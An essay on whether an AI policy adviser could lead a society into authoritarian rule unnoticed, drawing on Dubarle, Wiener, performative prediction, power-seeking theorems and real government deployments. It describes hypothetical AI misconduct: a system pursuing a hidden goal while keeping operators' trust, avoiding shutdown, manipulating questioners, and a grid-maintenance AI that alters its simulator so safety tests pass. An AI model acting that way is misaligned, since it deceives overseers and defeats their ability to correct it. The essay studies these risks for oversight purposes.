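# Whether an AI policy adviser could lead a society into authoritarian rule without its operators noticing

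## The concern and where it began

An AI policy adviser is an AI system that analyses data and recommends policies to officials, who decide whether to adopt them. Some governments already take advice from such systems. An adviser's operators are the people who run it, set its objective and answer for its use. The objective is what they built it or told it to improve, such as public safety or the health of a population. Officials can rarely measure these things directly, so they use a measurable proxy, such as reported crime for safety.

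The concern is that an AI policy adviser could recommend a series of measures that each look reasonable but together lead a country into authoritarian rule, without anyone in charge having chosen that result. Under authoritarian rule, fair elections cannot remove those in power, and courts, press and opposition cannot effectively check them. Whether a country fits this definition depends on whether its voters can remove the government, regardless of how many cameras it has or how safe, prosperous and contented its people are.

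Suppose a government's AI adviser aims to reduce reported crime. It recommends giving the police access to transport records. A year later it recommends requiring permits for large gatherings, then delaying press reports that might provoke imitators, then extending the terms of officials who were in office when the figures improved. There is a decent case for each measure, and reported crime may fall every time. Advice that consistently moves policy toward one result is steering, whether or not the system represents that result as a goal. An observer can therefore look for steering in the record of the system's recommendations without first settling what goes on inside it.

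### Dubarle's governing machine

The idea is about as old as the computer. In October 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December *Le Monde* printed an article about the book by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic. Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any working computers existed at the time, and none in France. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of French critics of computerised administration, reprints Dubarle's article.

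Dubarle began with the new machines, which collect information and work on it until they reach a decision. One might collect figures on production and markets, then work out how a situation would most probably develop, given the average psychology of the people in it. Human affairs allow only probabilities, but Dubarle thought machines could still forecast them, because anti-aircraft predictors already forecast the path of a pilot who knows that gunners are firing at him. He also thought a machine could find the best decision, at least within limits, since a machine could play chess. He argued that government resembles a game in John von Neumann's sense, in which each player chooses moves in view of what the others may do, though it has a great many players and an incomplete set of rules. A State with the machine would be the best-informed player at every level and the only coordinator of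 all the partial decisions. It could leave everyone else to choose between quick ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using violence from outside the game.

Dubarle then raised the difficulty that the rules of this game change during play, sometimes very quickly, in response to the situations it produces and people's reactions to each result. His example was the American presidential election of that autumn, which Harry Truman won although the Gallup poll had forecast his defeat. The example is weak because Dubarle offered no evidence that the poll itself had moved any voters. Changing rules make prediction unstable, and as far as Dubarle could judge, only two conditions could stabilize it. One is a public so unaware that skilled players can exploit it, and these players may take steps to keep it unaware. The other is a public willing to leave its decisions to one or a few players,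 who hold arbitrary privileges for the sake of a stable game. This led him to his Leviathan, a world state in which deliberate injustice might be the only possible condition for "the statistical happiness of the masses".

English readers know the passage from *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), which quotes it at length in a translation that blurs a point of some importance. In the English text, the machine works from "quantities which it is possible to measure". The French, "mesures qu'il est possible de prendre", more naturally means the steps that a government could take, and Triclot also reads the machine as modelling the effects of policies. On that reading, Dubarle's machine compares policies by their likely results, which is close to what an AI policy adviser does.

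The rulers Dubarle imagined, however, know what they are doing. In the French text the injustice is "consciente d'elle-même", conscious of itself. He described a tyranny that somebody has chosen, and the idea of an unnoticed one came later. He also came to see the matter as less urgent, and by September 1950, Triclot reports, he was telling readers of the review *Esprit* that the resources for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

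### Does prediction need a submissive public?

Dubarle said that his two conditions stabilise prediction in the mathematical sense, so we can check his claim mathematically. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the argument in its simplest form. Let ŷ be the forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome after people have heard it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If R is continuous, so that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, at least one such forecast exists. This is because the graph of R is then an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side, and it must touch the diagonal where R(ŷ) = ŷ.

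In an invented example, a candidate's supporters are less likely to vote when they hear that she is ahead, and her percentage of the vote is 66 minus one fifth of the percentage the pollster announces. If he announces 60, she gets 54 and he is wrong, but if he announces 55, she gets 55 and he is right. To predict correctly, he needs only to know how the voters react, and none of them has to be ignorant or obedient. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that for most self-defeating public predictions at least one correct prediction exists.

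The result has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled whole economies under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Continuity can also fail. Suppose that any forecast of 50 per cent or more alarms a candidate's opponents and she gets 40, while any lower forecast leaves her with 60. No single forecast then comes true. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who can choose forecasts partly at random can always make them match outcomes on average, across a whole set of tests fixed beforehand, however abruptly people react. Here he could toss a coin to choose between 50 and 49.9. Forecast and outcome would both average about 50, and a test too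 coarse to distinguish the two forecasts would show no error.

So Dubarle was wrong to think that only ignorance or deference can stabilize a forecast. Still, writing his two conditions in the same notation shows what a ruler would gain from them. If the public is unaware, R is constant, so the outcome is the same whatever the forecaster says, and he is back to ordinary forecasting. If the public defers completely, R(ŷ) = ŷ for every forecast, so he can choose the outcome by announcing it.

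Complete deference also affects the forecaster's score. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes people do something with exactly that probability. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that things happen as often as he said they would. But his expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when he announces one half and zero when he announces 0 or 1. He therefore scores best when everyone's conduct is certain, whatever that conduct is. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in what people do. Good calibration therefore cannot show that the forecasts have led to a good state of affairs, or even a very predictable one.

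Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published, and something has to determine which one the public hears. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes training procedures for AI forecasters that lead to honest forecasts but leave the choice among them to accidents such as the starting point. It suggests that these procedures could be safer because the model does not pick the forecast to serve a goal. Even without that motive, an accident repeated over many forecasts could push a society in one direction.

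Part of Dubarle's objection still holds. In these proofs, people react in a fixed way, even if the forecaster does not know what it is. In the basic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, redeploying the same forecasting system always produces the same data. Dubarle's players change their rules over time, so a forecast that would have come true last year may fail this year. A submissive public makes prediction easier to sustain and far more useful to whoever governs, though good prediction does not require one. An adviser that scores better when people are predictable may also score better under policies that make them predictable.

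### Wiener's reply and his change of emphasis

Wiener admired the article but saw a different danger. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he replied that a person or a bloc might use such machines, "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else, or that political leaders might govern by techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. In his view, people's variety had protected them so far, because the machine could not account for the range of things they may do. It could dominate only a society in which the differences among individuals had disappeared.

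He also thought that a governing machine of a sort was already running on both sides of the Cold War, made up of groups of officials who applied game theory. This means that a bureaucracy can do the same harm as a computer if its officials follow a procedure without asking what it is for. The same chapter distinguishes what a learning machine tends to do from what its builders have made impossible for it. It ends by warning that, even if nobody intends harm, a machine that learns may make decisions that its owners would not have made or could not accept.

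By the end of the decade this had become his main theme. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put into it. He cited a checkers (draughts) program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had written it, using tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener argued that as a machine learns, its designer and operator lose an effective understanding of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions. They may well be able to understand it in principle, but manage to do so only after it has finished the task, when criticism no longer helps.

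He also compared operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but fall because they receive no signals about the position of their limbs. Operators can similarly have full power to switch a machine off but lack the information to know when they should.

In Wiener's examples, the machine does what it was told. A bottle factory run for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned war from a war game may win on points at the cost of national survival if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener therefore advises making sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

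In the earlier book, somebody uses the machine against other people. The factory owner in Wiener's 1960 essay has no enemy and no bad intention, yet he ruins himself. Dubarle's account had no such example of unintended harm, and the worry about AI policy advisers comes more from this example than from the Leviathan. Wiener's fear of machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene does not carry over to a policy adviser, which has to wait for an official's signature. His point about missing information still applies, because it does not depend on speed.

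### Three routes to a result that nobody chose

The simplest way an AI adviser could lead a society into authoritarian rule is by doing exactly what its operators asked when they left something important out of its objective. If the objective counts reported crime but gives no weight to a free press, a measure that reduces reported crime and damages the press is scored as an improvement. This can happen in a system that has no preference for authoritarian rule, so an engineer who searched it for one would find nothing.

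Another route is a feedback loop, in which the system's advice changes the data it learns from or the data its operators use to judge it. Suppose a policy makes people afraid to complain. Complaints fall, the operators read the fall as success, and the adviser recommends more of the same. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a predictive model can reduce its error by fitting the world as it is or by shifting the world toward data on which error is lower. They compare the point where this process settles to an echo chamber, because the data gathered there give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists. A complete objective would not prevent this, because the problem is in the data used to measure whether the country is meeting it.

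The remaining route is a hidden goal, which the operators neither chose nor know about and which the system pursues through its advice. Rewriting the official objective may not help, because the system is not really pursuing it and may produce good results on the official measures only to keep the operators' trust. This route requires the most capable system of the three, since the system must represent a goal and choose its advice to serve it. The other two require only an ordinary optimiser and inattentive people. They can also combine, with an incomplete objective starting a drift that a feedback loop then conceals.

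All three differ from the case of a ruler who knowingly uses AI to repress, which Dubarle feared and Wiener raised in his first reply to him. In that case, the operators understand the result and want it, or they work for someone who does. Better tests of the adviser would not protect anyone, because the people who read the test reports are the problem, and the remedy has to come from whatever courts, voters or opposition are left. An unintended case can also become a deliberate one over time. Officials who gained extraordinary powers without meaning to may later notice and decide to keep them, or their successors may.

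"Without its operators noticing" can mean two things. Operators may miss the individual steps because the recommendations are too numerous or too technical, and officials sign them without examining them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, makes this more likely. Operators may also read, debate and amend each recommendation and approve it for good reasons, but miss their combined effect because nobody compares the country after all the measures with the country before the first one.

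More time and more expert staff would help officials who miss individual steps, but would do little for those who examine each step and miss where the steps are leading. It might even reassure them, since each decision really was careful. These officials lack a record that goes back to the beginning and somebody whose job is to read it. Near the end of his essay, Wiener reversed his point about speed and noted that a person may also have to work with a process much slower than himself, giving "a portion of political history" as one example. A minister who holds office for four years and approves six measures out of a series of thirty could judge all six correctly without ever seeing the series.

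## Establish what the system advises on and who can refuse it

A minister who sees only six of thirty measures can still refuse any of the six if refusing is practical. That depends on how much the AI policy adviser has done before a measure reaches him. The table sets out five levels of influence, using the earlier example of an adviser that aims to reduce reported crime.

| Level | Example | If the minister does nothing |
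|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence | The system reports that thefts cluster around stations | Nothing changes |
| Ranking options | It recommends police access to transport records over extra patrols | Nothing changes |
| Drafting rules | It writes the regulation that gives the police access | Nothing changes |
| Deciding unless an official objects | The regulation takes effect after 14 days unless the minister stops it | The police get access |
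| Deciding alone | The system gives the police access | The police already have access |

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a longer scale of this kind in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. A system that decides alone is strictly no longer an adviser, but governments may use the same software to advise in one department and to decide in another. An overseer therefore needs to place each kind of decision on the scale separately.

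The last column changes at the fourth row because, from there on, measures can take effect when a busy official neglects them. Suppose a system produces 200 measures a year and the minister's office has time to examine 50. If the minister signs only what his office has examined, at most 50 take effect. If measures take effect unless he objects, at least 150 take effect unexamined.

A system can also have a great deal of influence from the top rows of the table. Suppose three ministers must choose between a curfew, more patrols and better street lighting. The interior minister ranks them in that order. The finance minister prefers patrols, then lighting, then the curfew, and the health minister prefers lighting, then the curfew, then patrols. By two votes to one, the curfew beats patrols, patrols beat lighting, and lighting beats the curfew. If the adviser suggests that they first choose between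 patrols and lighting, patrols win and then lose to the curfew. If they begin with the curfew and patrols, they end up with lighting, and if they begin with the curfew and lighting, they end up with patrols. All three vote honestly, but whoever proposes the order determines the result. (This works only when preferences run in a circle, as they do here. An option that would beat each of the others wins in any order.)

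One way to measure the system's influence is to have officials write down their own choice before they see its advice. The share of recommendations they accept is a poor measure, because they might have done the same thing anyway. If they accept 90 recommendations out of 100 and 70 of those match what they had written down, the advice changed 20 decisions. If only 30 match, it changed 60. Even this test misses any influence over which subjects come up for decision.

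### The United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). It was to support decision-making, analyse these bodies' decisions in real time, give technical advice and make policies more efficient. The National's *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025) described it as a non-voting member of the boards. An undated Abu Dhabi Media Office page, *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes the membership as already in force.

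The government gave more detail about a second system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which the cabinet approved on 2 September 2026. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet. They compare each subject with practice abroad and with national priorities, base their recommendations on an approved set of sources, and follow up on decisions around the clock. The National (2026) adds that the system connects new topics to past cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on each subject, which puts it at least at the level of ranking options. The announcement leaves unclear whether the system is separate from the National Artificial Intelligence System or the same adviser under a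 new name.

Other parts of the programme sit further down the table. In April 2025 the cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to link the country's laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services. The office's AI system is meant to track the daily effects of laws, regularly suggest changes to them, and shorten the legislative process, including drafting, by up to 70 per cent, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The government was still developing the system in January 2026, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), which reports a speech by Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general. In the speech, Al Hammadi said that AI may inform decisions but authority must stay with people.

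Three months later the government announced a plan to move half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The two statements are compatible if people keep the policy decisions and software handles routine services. That division fits the first services the cabinet chose in May, which were for residents, businesses and the general public, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. But in September the cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its own decisions, and the published description could fit either software that prepares and circulates papers or something that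 leaves ministers less to do.

The plan was still expanding in late November 2026. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports a new strategy that keeps the 50 per cent target and aims to at least halve the time needed to carry out government operations and develop strategies. These targets show what the government wants, not what its systems already do.

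In April 2026 the government had also renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews policies and legislation from federal bodies, makes recommendations to the cabinet, and supervises the spread of AI through the federal government. The same ministers therefore screen proposals and promote the technology that helps to produce them.

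The Cabinet AI Advisor serves both this council and the cabinet. Since the National Artificial Intelligence System also has a place on the boards of federal bodies, a proposal could receive AI advice three times before it becomes policy. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain flaw one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand, but three opinions from the same model working from the same data may all miss it nearly one time in ten. The government has not said in these announcements whether the systems share a model, so an outsider cannot tell which figure is closer.

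Ministers may formally be free to reject the advice. But under the April plan, the government will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI. Although this is different from assessing whether they follow its recommendations, a minister who often overruled the system might reasonably worry about looking like a slow adopter.

The announcements describe functions and targets but leave out the system's objective, the contents of the approved sources, the advice it has given and how often ministers have refused it. The government lists confidentiality as a core principle of the system, and some secrecy is normal for cabinet papers. But outsiders can't ask what the objective omits unless they know what it is, and without a record of refusals nobody can tell whether ministers check the advice or simply sign it. Sultan AlRaeesi, an Emirati specialist in AI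 policy, called for rules on transparency, validation and accountability in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026). A new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority will oversee AI, but it reports directly to the cabinet, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*.

The United Arab Emirates was authoritarian years before it introduced the AI system. Seven hereditary rulers hold final authority, and Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2019* (2019) gave the country 17 points out of 100. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives it 18, with zero for an elected head of government, for the opposition's chance of winning power, for free media and for independent courts. The Emirati case therefore cannot show whether an AI adviser weakens a democracy, but it is evidence of how quickly a government can bring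 one into its central institutions.

### Romania, Albania and the United States

Democracies have tried smaller versions. In March 2023 Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, presented ION, an AI system with the title of honorary adviser. It was meant to collect what Romanians wrote online and summarise their concerns for the government, which puts it in the top row of the table. Even in that role it would have had some influence, because its summaries would depend on whose posts it collected and how it grouped them. Ciucă left office that June, so any account of ION's influence must first establish whether his successors used it.

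In September 2025 Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister who would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees behind the appointment. On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected their case, finding that it could not review decrees of this kind and that the members lacked standing, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The decrees remain in force. Two judges would have struck the provisions down, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

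Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court's full reasons, published on 9 November, describe Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, a much more modest role than a minister's, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The judges added that AI cannot take over or transfer public powers and that institutions must be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with the data. The ruling settles who is legally responsible, but it does not establish how often officials depart from what Diella produces, which an overseer would need to know.

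The operators also matter, because even if no one can bribe the system, dishonest people can supply its data. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that the agency that built Diella is under investigation for corruption, although Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders.

In the United States, agencies have used AI to cut regulations and have planned to draft them with it. *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (Washington Post, 2025) describes a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration. Its builders wanted it to review about 200,000 federal regulations and mark around half for removal. At the housing department, it reviewed 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. One official who spent ten minutes checking each section would need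 about 180 hours, or more than four working weeks. An agency that adopts such a tool to save time may therefore skip the checks that would let someone refuse its recommendations.

In November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office told Reuters that the Department of Government Efficiency no longer existed as a central body. Anyone overseeing the tool would now first have to find out which agencies still use it and who is responsible for it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the transport department planned to have Gemini, Google's language model, write first drafts of regulations. This use belongs at the drafting level, and staff would still have to decide whether to issue what Gemini wrote.

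Lawmakers use these tools too. By the end of 2024, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI, and France had built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give both examples in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on Schneier on Security, and conclude that people are already governed "with" AI but will not be fully governed by it any time soon.

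### Is advice a kind of power?

The best grounds for thinking that an adviser has no power while people still govern come from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its environment, and argue that people can limit that power even as capability grows. They also expect AI to change society only as fast as organisations can absorb it. Applied to a policy adviser, their argument suggests that even brilliant advice has no effect until a ministry adopts it, a parliament funds it and officials carry it out, and that any of them can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor still take some risks from AI seriously, including democratic backsliding.

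Institutions do slow things down, but slowing a series of measures does not change its direction. Suppose an adviser recommends 30 measures, of which 10 weaken some check on the government. If officials refuse half of each kind, they adopt 15 measures, and 5 of them weaken a check. The proportion is still one third, so the checks still weaken, but half as fast. Refusals protect the country only if officials refuse the harmful measures more often than the others, which requires recognising which ones are harmful.

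*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines a purer case of the same problem, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act but could still be dangerous, partly because people act on its answers. However securely its builders confine it, a capable enough system could persuade or manipulate the person asking the questions. The paper mainly concerns systems far more intelligent than people, and no evidence shows that any government's AI adviser manipulates its ministers. But the danger of acting on a system's answers applies to ordinary software too, because a ministry that carries out a harmful recommendation causes the same harm whether the recommendation was manipulative or mistaken.

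One precaution discussed for an oracle AI is to reset it between questions, so that it cannot build up knowledge of the questioner or carry a plan from one answer to the next. The Cabinet AI Advisor does almost the opposite by connecting each new subject to earlier decisions. Consistent policy requires this memory, but ministers come and go, and the system may end up as the only participant that has followed the whole series of measures. An oracle also waits for a question, whereas the Emirati systems are meant to suggest changes to the law and follow up decisions without being asked. A system that raises subjects itself has some control over the agenda.

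Advice can also give power to the people who control the adviser. Schneier and Sanders point out that legislative offices which use AI mainly to write down the wishes of party leaders hand their power to those leaders. Similarly, a cabinet office that sets the objective and approves the sources for every ministry's adviser gains influence over all the ministries, even if the software has none.

The objection holds in some conditions. An adviser has little power if officials have their own evidence and staff, enough time to use them, and nothing to lose by refusing its advice. Its power is also more limited if the questions are narrow and somebody can check the answers, such as how many pupils will enrol in school next year. The same is true if some of the people who can refuse don't use the adviser, such as an opposition party with its own researchers or a court that hears from both sides.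 Where these conditions are missing, officials may still sign every decision, but automation bias can influence them more.

### Questions an overseer should be able to answer

- On which subjects does the system advise, and can it raise new ones itself?
- At which level of the table does it work for each kind of decision, and who can move it to another level?
- What happens to a recommendation if no official responds?
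- Who set the objective, who chose the data, and may the overseer see both?
- Which other bodies receive advice on the same proposal, and does it come from the same model?
- Who can refuse a recommendation, how long do they have, and what evidence do they get from elsewhere?
- How many recommendations did officials refuse or change last year, and what happened to those officials?
- Where is the full record of past advice, including the advice that nobody followed?
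- Who can switch the system off, and could the department still do its work the next day?

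## Check what the objective leaves out

An overseer who has the adviser's objective can examine it before the system gives any advice. She can list what people in the country value and cross out everything whose decline would lower the adviser's score. Even if the system pursues the objective faithfully, the objective does not protect whatever remains on the list.

A 2019 essay in The Conversation describes how the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich and computer scientist Victor Glushkov imagined officials choosing a goal, such as maximum butter production, and machines working out the policy to reach it. The essay warns that a system built for one task tends to have unwanted side effects, as when a factory optimised for output pollutes its surroundings. It also cites the objection of the liberal economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich von Hayek that planners would lack signals of whether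 their solutions were any good. Prices provide such a signal for butter, but an independent court has no price, so no figure records the loss to the country when a court weakens.

### How an incomplete objective does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem mathematically. A person values several attributes of the world, and her utility rises with each of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point, increasing one means reducing another. She gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The machine then improves the objective in small steps, as far as the resources allow.

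Their first theorem shows that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above that level. Cutting it slightly would free resources for an attribute in the objective and raise the score, so the process would not yet have settled. The machine cuts omitted attributes only to free these resources.

This does little harm if the lowest possible level is tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which the person must end up badly off. One is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. (The set of feasible states that reach a given utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) This holds, for example, if each attribute contributes separately to utility, uses up resources at a rate that stays above some fixed positive minimum, and adds less utility the more of it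 there is. The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then, for any given level of utility, continued optimisation takes the person below it if that attribute's lowest possible level is low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. This happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

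This invented example shows what an adviser's operators would see. A society divides 12 units of resources among safety (s), income (w) and freedom (f). The true value to the population is ln s + ln w + ln f, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The adviser's objective is ln s + ln w, which omits freedom. Any resources its advice takes from freedom go equally to safety and income.

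| Freedom | Safety and income (each) | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |

Suppose the country starts with 8 units of freedom and little safety or income. The first restrictions make people better off, because true value rises until freedom falls to 4. Operators who review the adviser at that point will correctly conclude that its advice has helped. After that, true value falls while the objective keeps rising, so the operators can't detect the decline from the objective alone. By the time freedom is down to 1, the official figures are the best they have been, but people are worse off than they were at the start.

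As freedom falls, further cuts add less to the objective but destroy more of the value it leaves out. Cutting freedom from 4 to 2 adds 0.45 to the objective and lowers true value by 0.25. Cutting it from 1 to 0.1 adds only 0.16 and lowers true value by 2.15. At 0.1, a further small cut destroys about 60 times as much value in freedom as it adds in safety and income, but a system that fully optimises the objective will still recommend it. An overseer should therefore scrutinise restrictions that bring very small improvements, especially from an adviser with a long record of success.

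NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), published the referees' reports. One referee objects that the paper's result depends heavily on the assumption of steady increase in every attribute. Another objects that the model presupposes a machine able to do almost anything, whereas engineers build and test real systems for limited tasks. The second objection still holds for software that forecasts school enrolment, but it applies less to something like the Emirati Cabinet AI Advisor, which assesses every subject that comes before the cabinet. The objections limit the theorem's use without making it false. An overseer can use it to identify which conditions to check: whether the omitted goods compete with the measured ones, how far they can fall, and whether anyone will stop the process. It can't be used to calculate the probability that a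 particular adviser will do harm.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar result by asking how much information a safe objective would need. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how those outcomes came about. In their example, an AI system maintains software for an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes reduce outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

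The designers could rule out that trick once they had seen it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. In simplified notation, the theorem is that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what its designers want. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and p is the best chance that a capable system has of bringing about any single outcome that somebody might specify. If p is one in a million, the requirement is a million times D. However, the proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Human values are more regular than that, since someone who objects to closing one newspaper will probably object to closing the next. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes would not help much, but their argument also assumes that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. The result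 is a good reason to doubt that anyone can write a complete objective for a whole country, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many bits that would take.

### Why state control helps with so many objectives

Leaving freedom out of the objective matters more because restricting freedom can help with many objectives. A government that gains the power to read transport records, ban gatherings and postpone elections can still do everything it could do before, so its best plan for almost any objective is at least as good as it was. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a general version of this argument mathematically.

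A Markov decision process models an agent that moves among a set of states, choosing an action and collecting rewards in each. The power of a state can be defined, roughly, as the average reward that an optimal agent could go on to obtain from it, taken over many possible reward functions. Suppose each final state has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one of these states has an expected reward of one half. If it can choose the better of two, its expected reward rises to two thirds, and with nine to choose from it rises to nine tenths.

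The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of two. Whenever left is best, swapping the left state's reward with that of a state on the right makes right best. With three different rewards, left is best in a third of the arrangements and right in two thirds. The same reasoning applies to being switched off, which usually leads to a single state with no way out. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run does better by avoiding shutdown.

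Agreement among advisers can mislead an overseer if their objectives all leave out the same thing. Suppose separate systems for policing, public health and tax collection all recommend giving the government access to the same personal data. Access to data gives all three more options. If all three objectives omit privacy, their agreement is no evidence that the access is worth the loss of privacy, even though their objectives differ.

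The theorem concerns optimal policies in finite models, so it does not show that any trained system seeks power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that agents can only partly observe most real tasks. The claim about "most reward functions" gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues also say that they do not yet understand formally when one agent gains power at the expense of others, which is the main question when a state gains power over its citizens. The theorem does not directly cover advisers either, because its agent carries out its own plan.

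In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals. He argues that this does not show that many intelligent agents will pursue power, let alone that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He also reports telling GPT-4o, a language model, that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

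So an adviser built on a language model, unlike a plain optimiser, may supply some of the values that its instructions omit. But Thorstad tested the model with a monstrous proposal, to infect the whole population. A model that refuses to do that might still rank a permit system for large gatherings first, because the system has respectable arguments behind it. His criticism also has less force against the concern about policy advisers, because a country can lose its free elections without a permanent catastrophe for humanity.

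*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A single recommendation about transport records offers no such chance. But if the paper is right, the idea becomes a more reliable predictor as courts and parliaments weaken, because each further measure then brings the government closer to complete control.

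### Two systems that learned to design policy

Researchers have built systems that learn policies from an objective, though only for small artificial economies. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce simulated workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The workers learned to earn as much as they could for their effort, while another learning system set their income taxes. That system's objective was productivity multiplied by equality of income. Multiplying the two was sensible because a policy that sacrifices either one completely scores zero.

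In simulation, the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than taxes from a leading economic formula developed by Emmanuel Saez. When people recruited online played a game with the same rules, such taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula did, so the simulated gain did not fully carry over to people.

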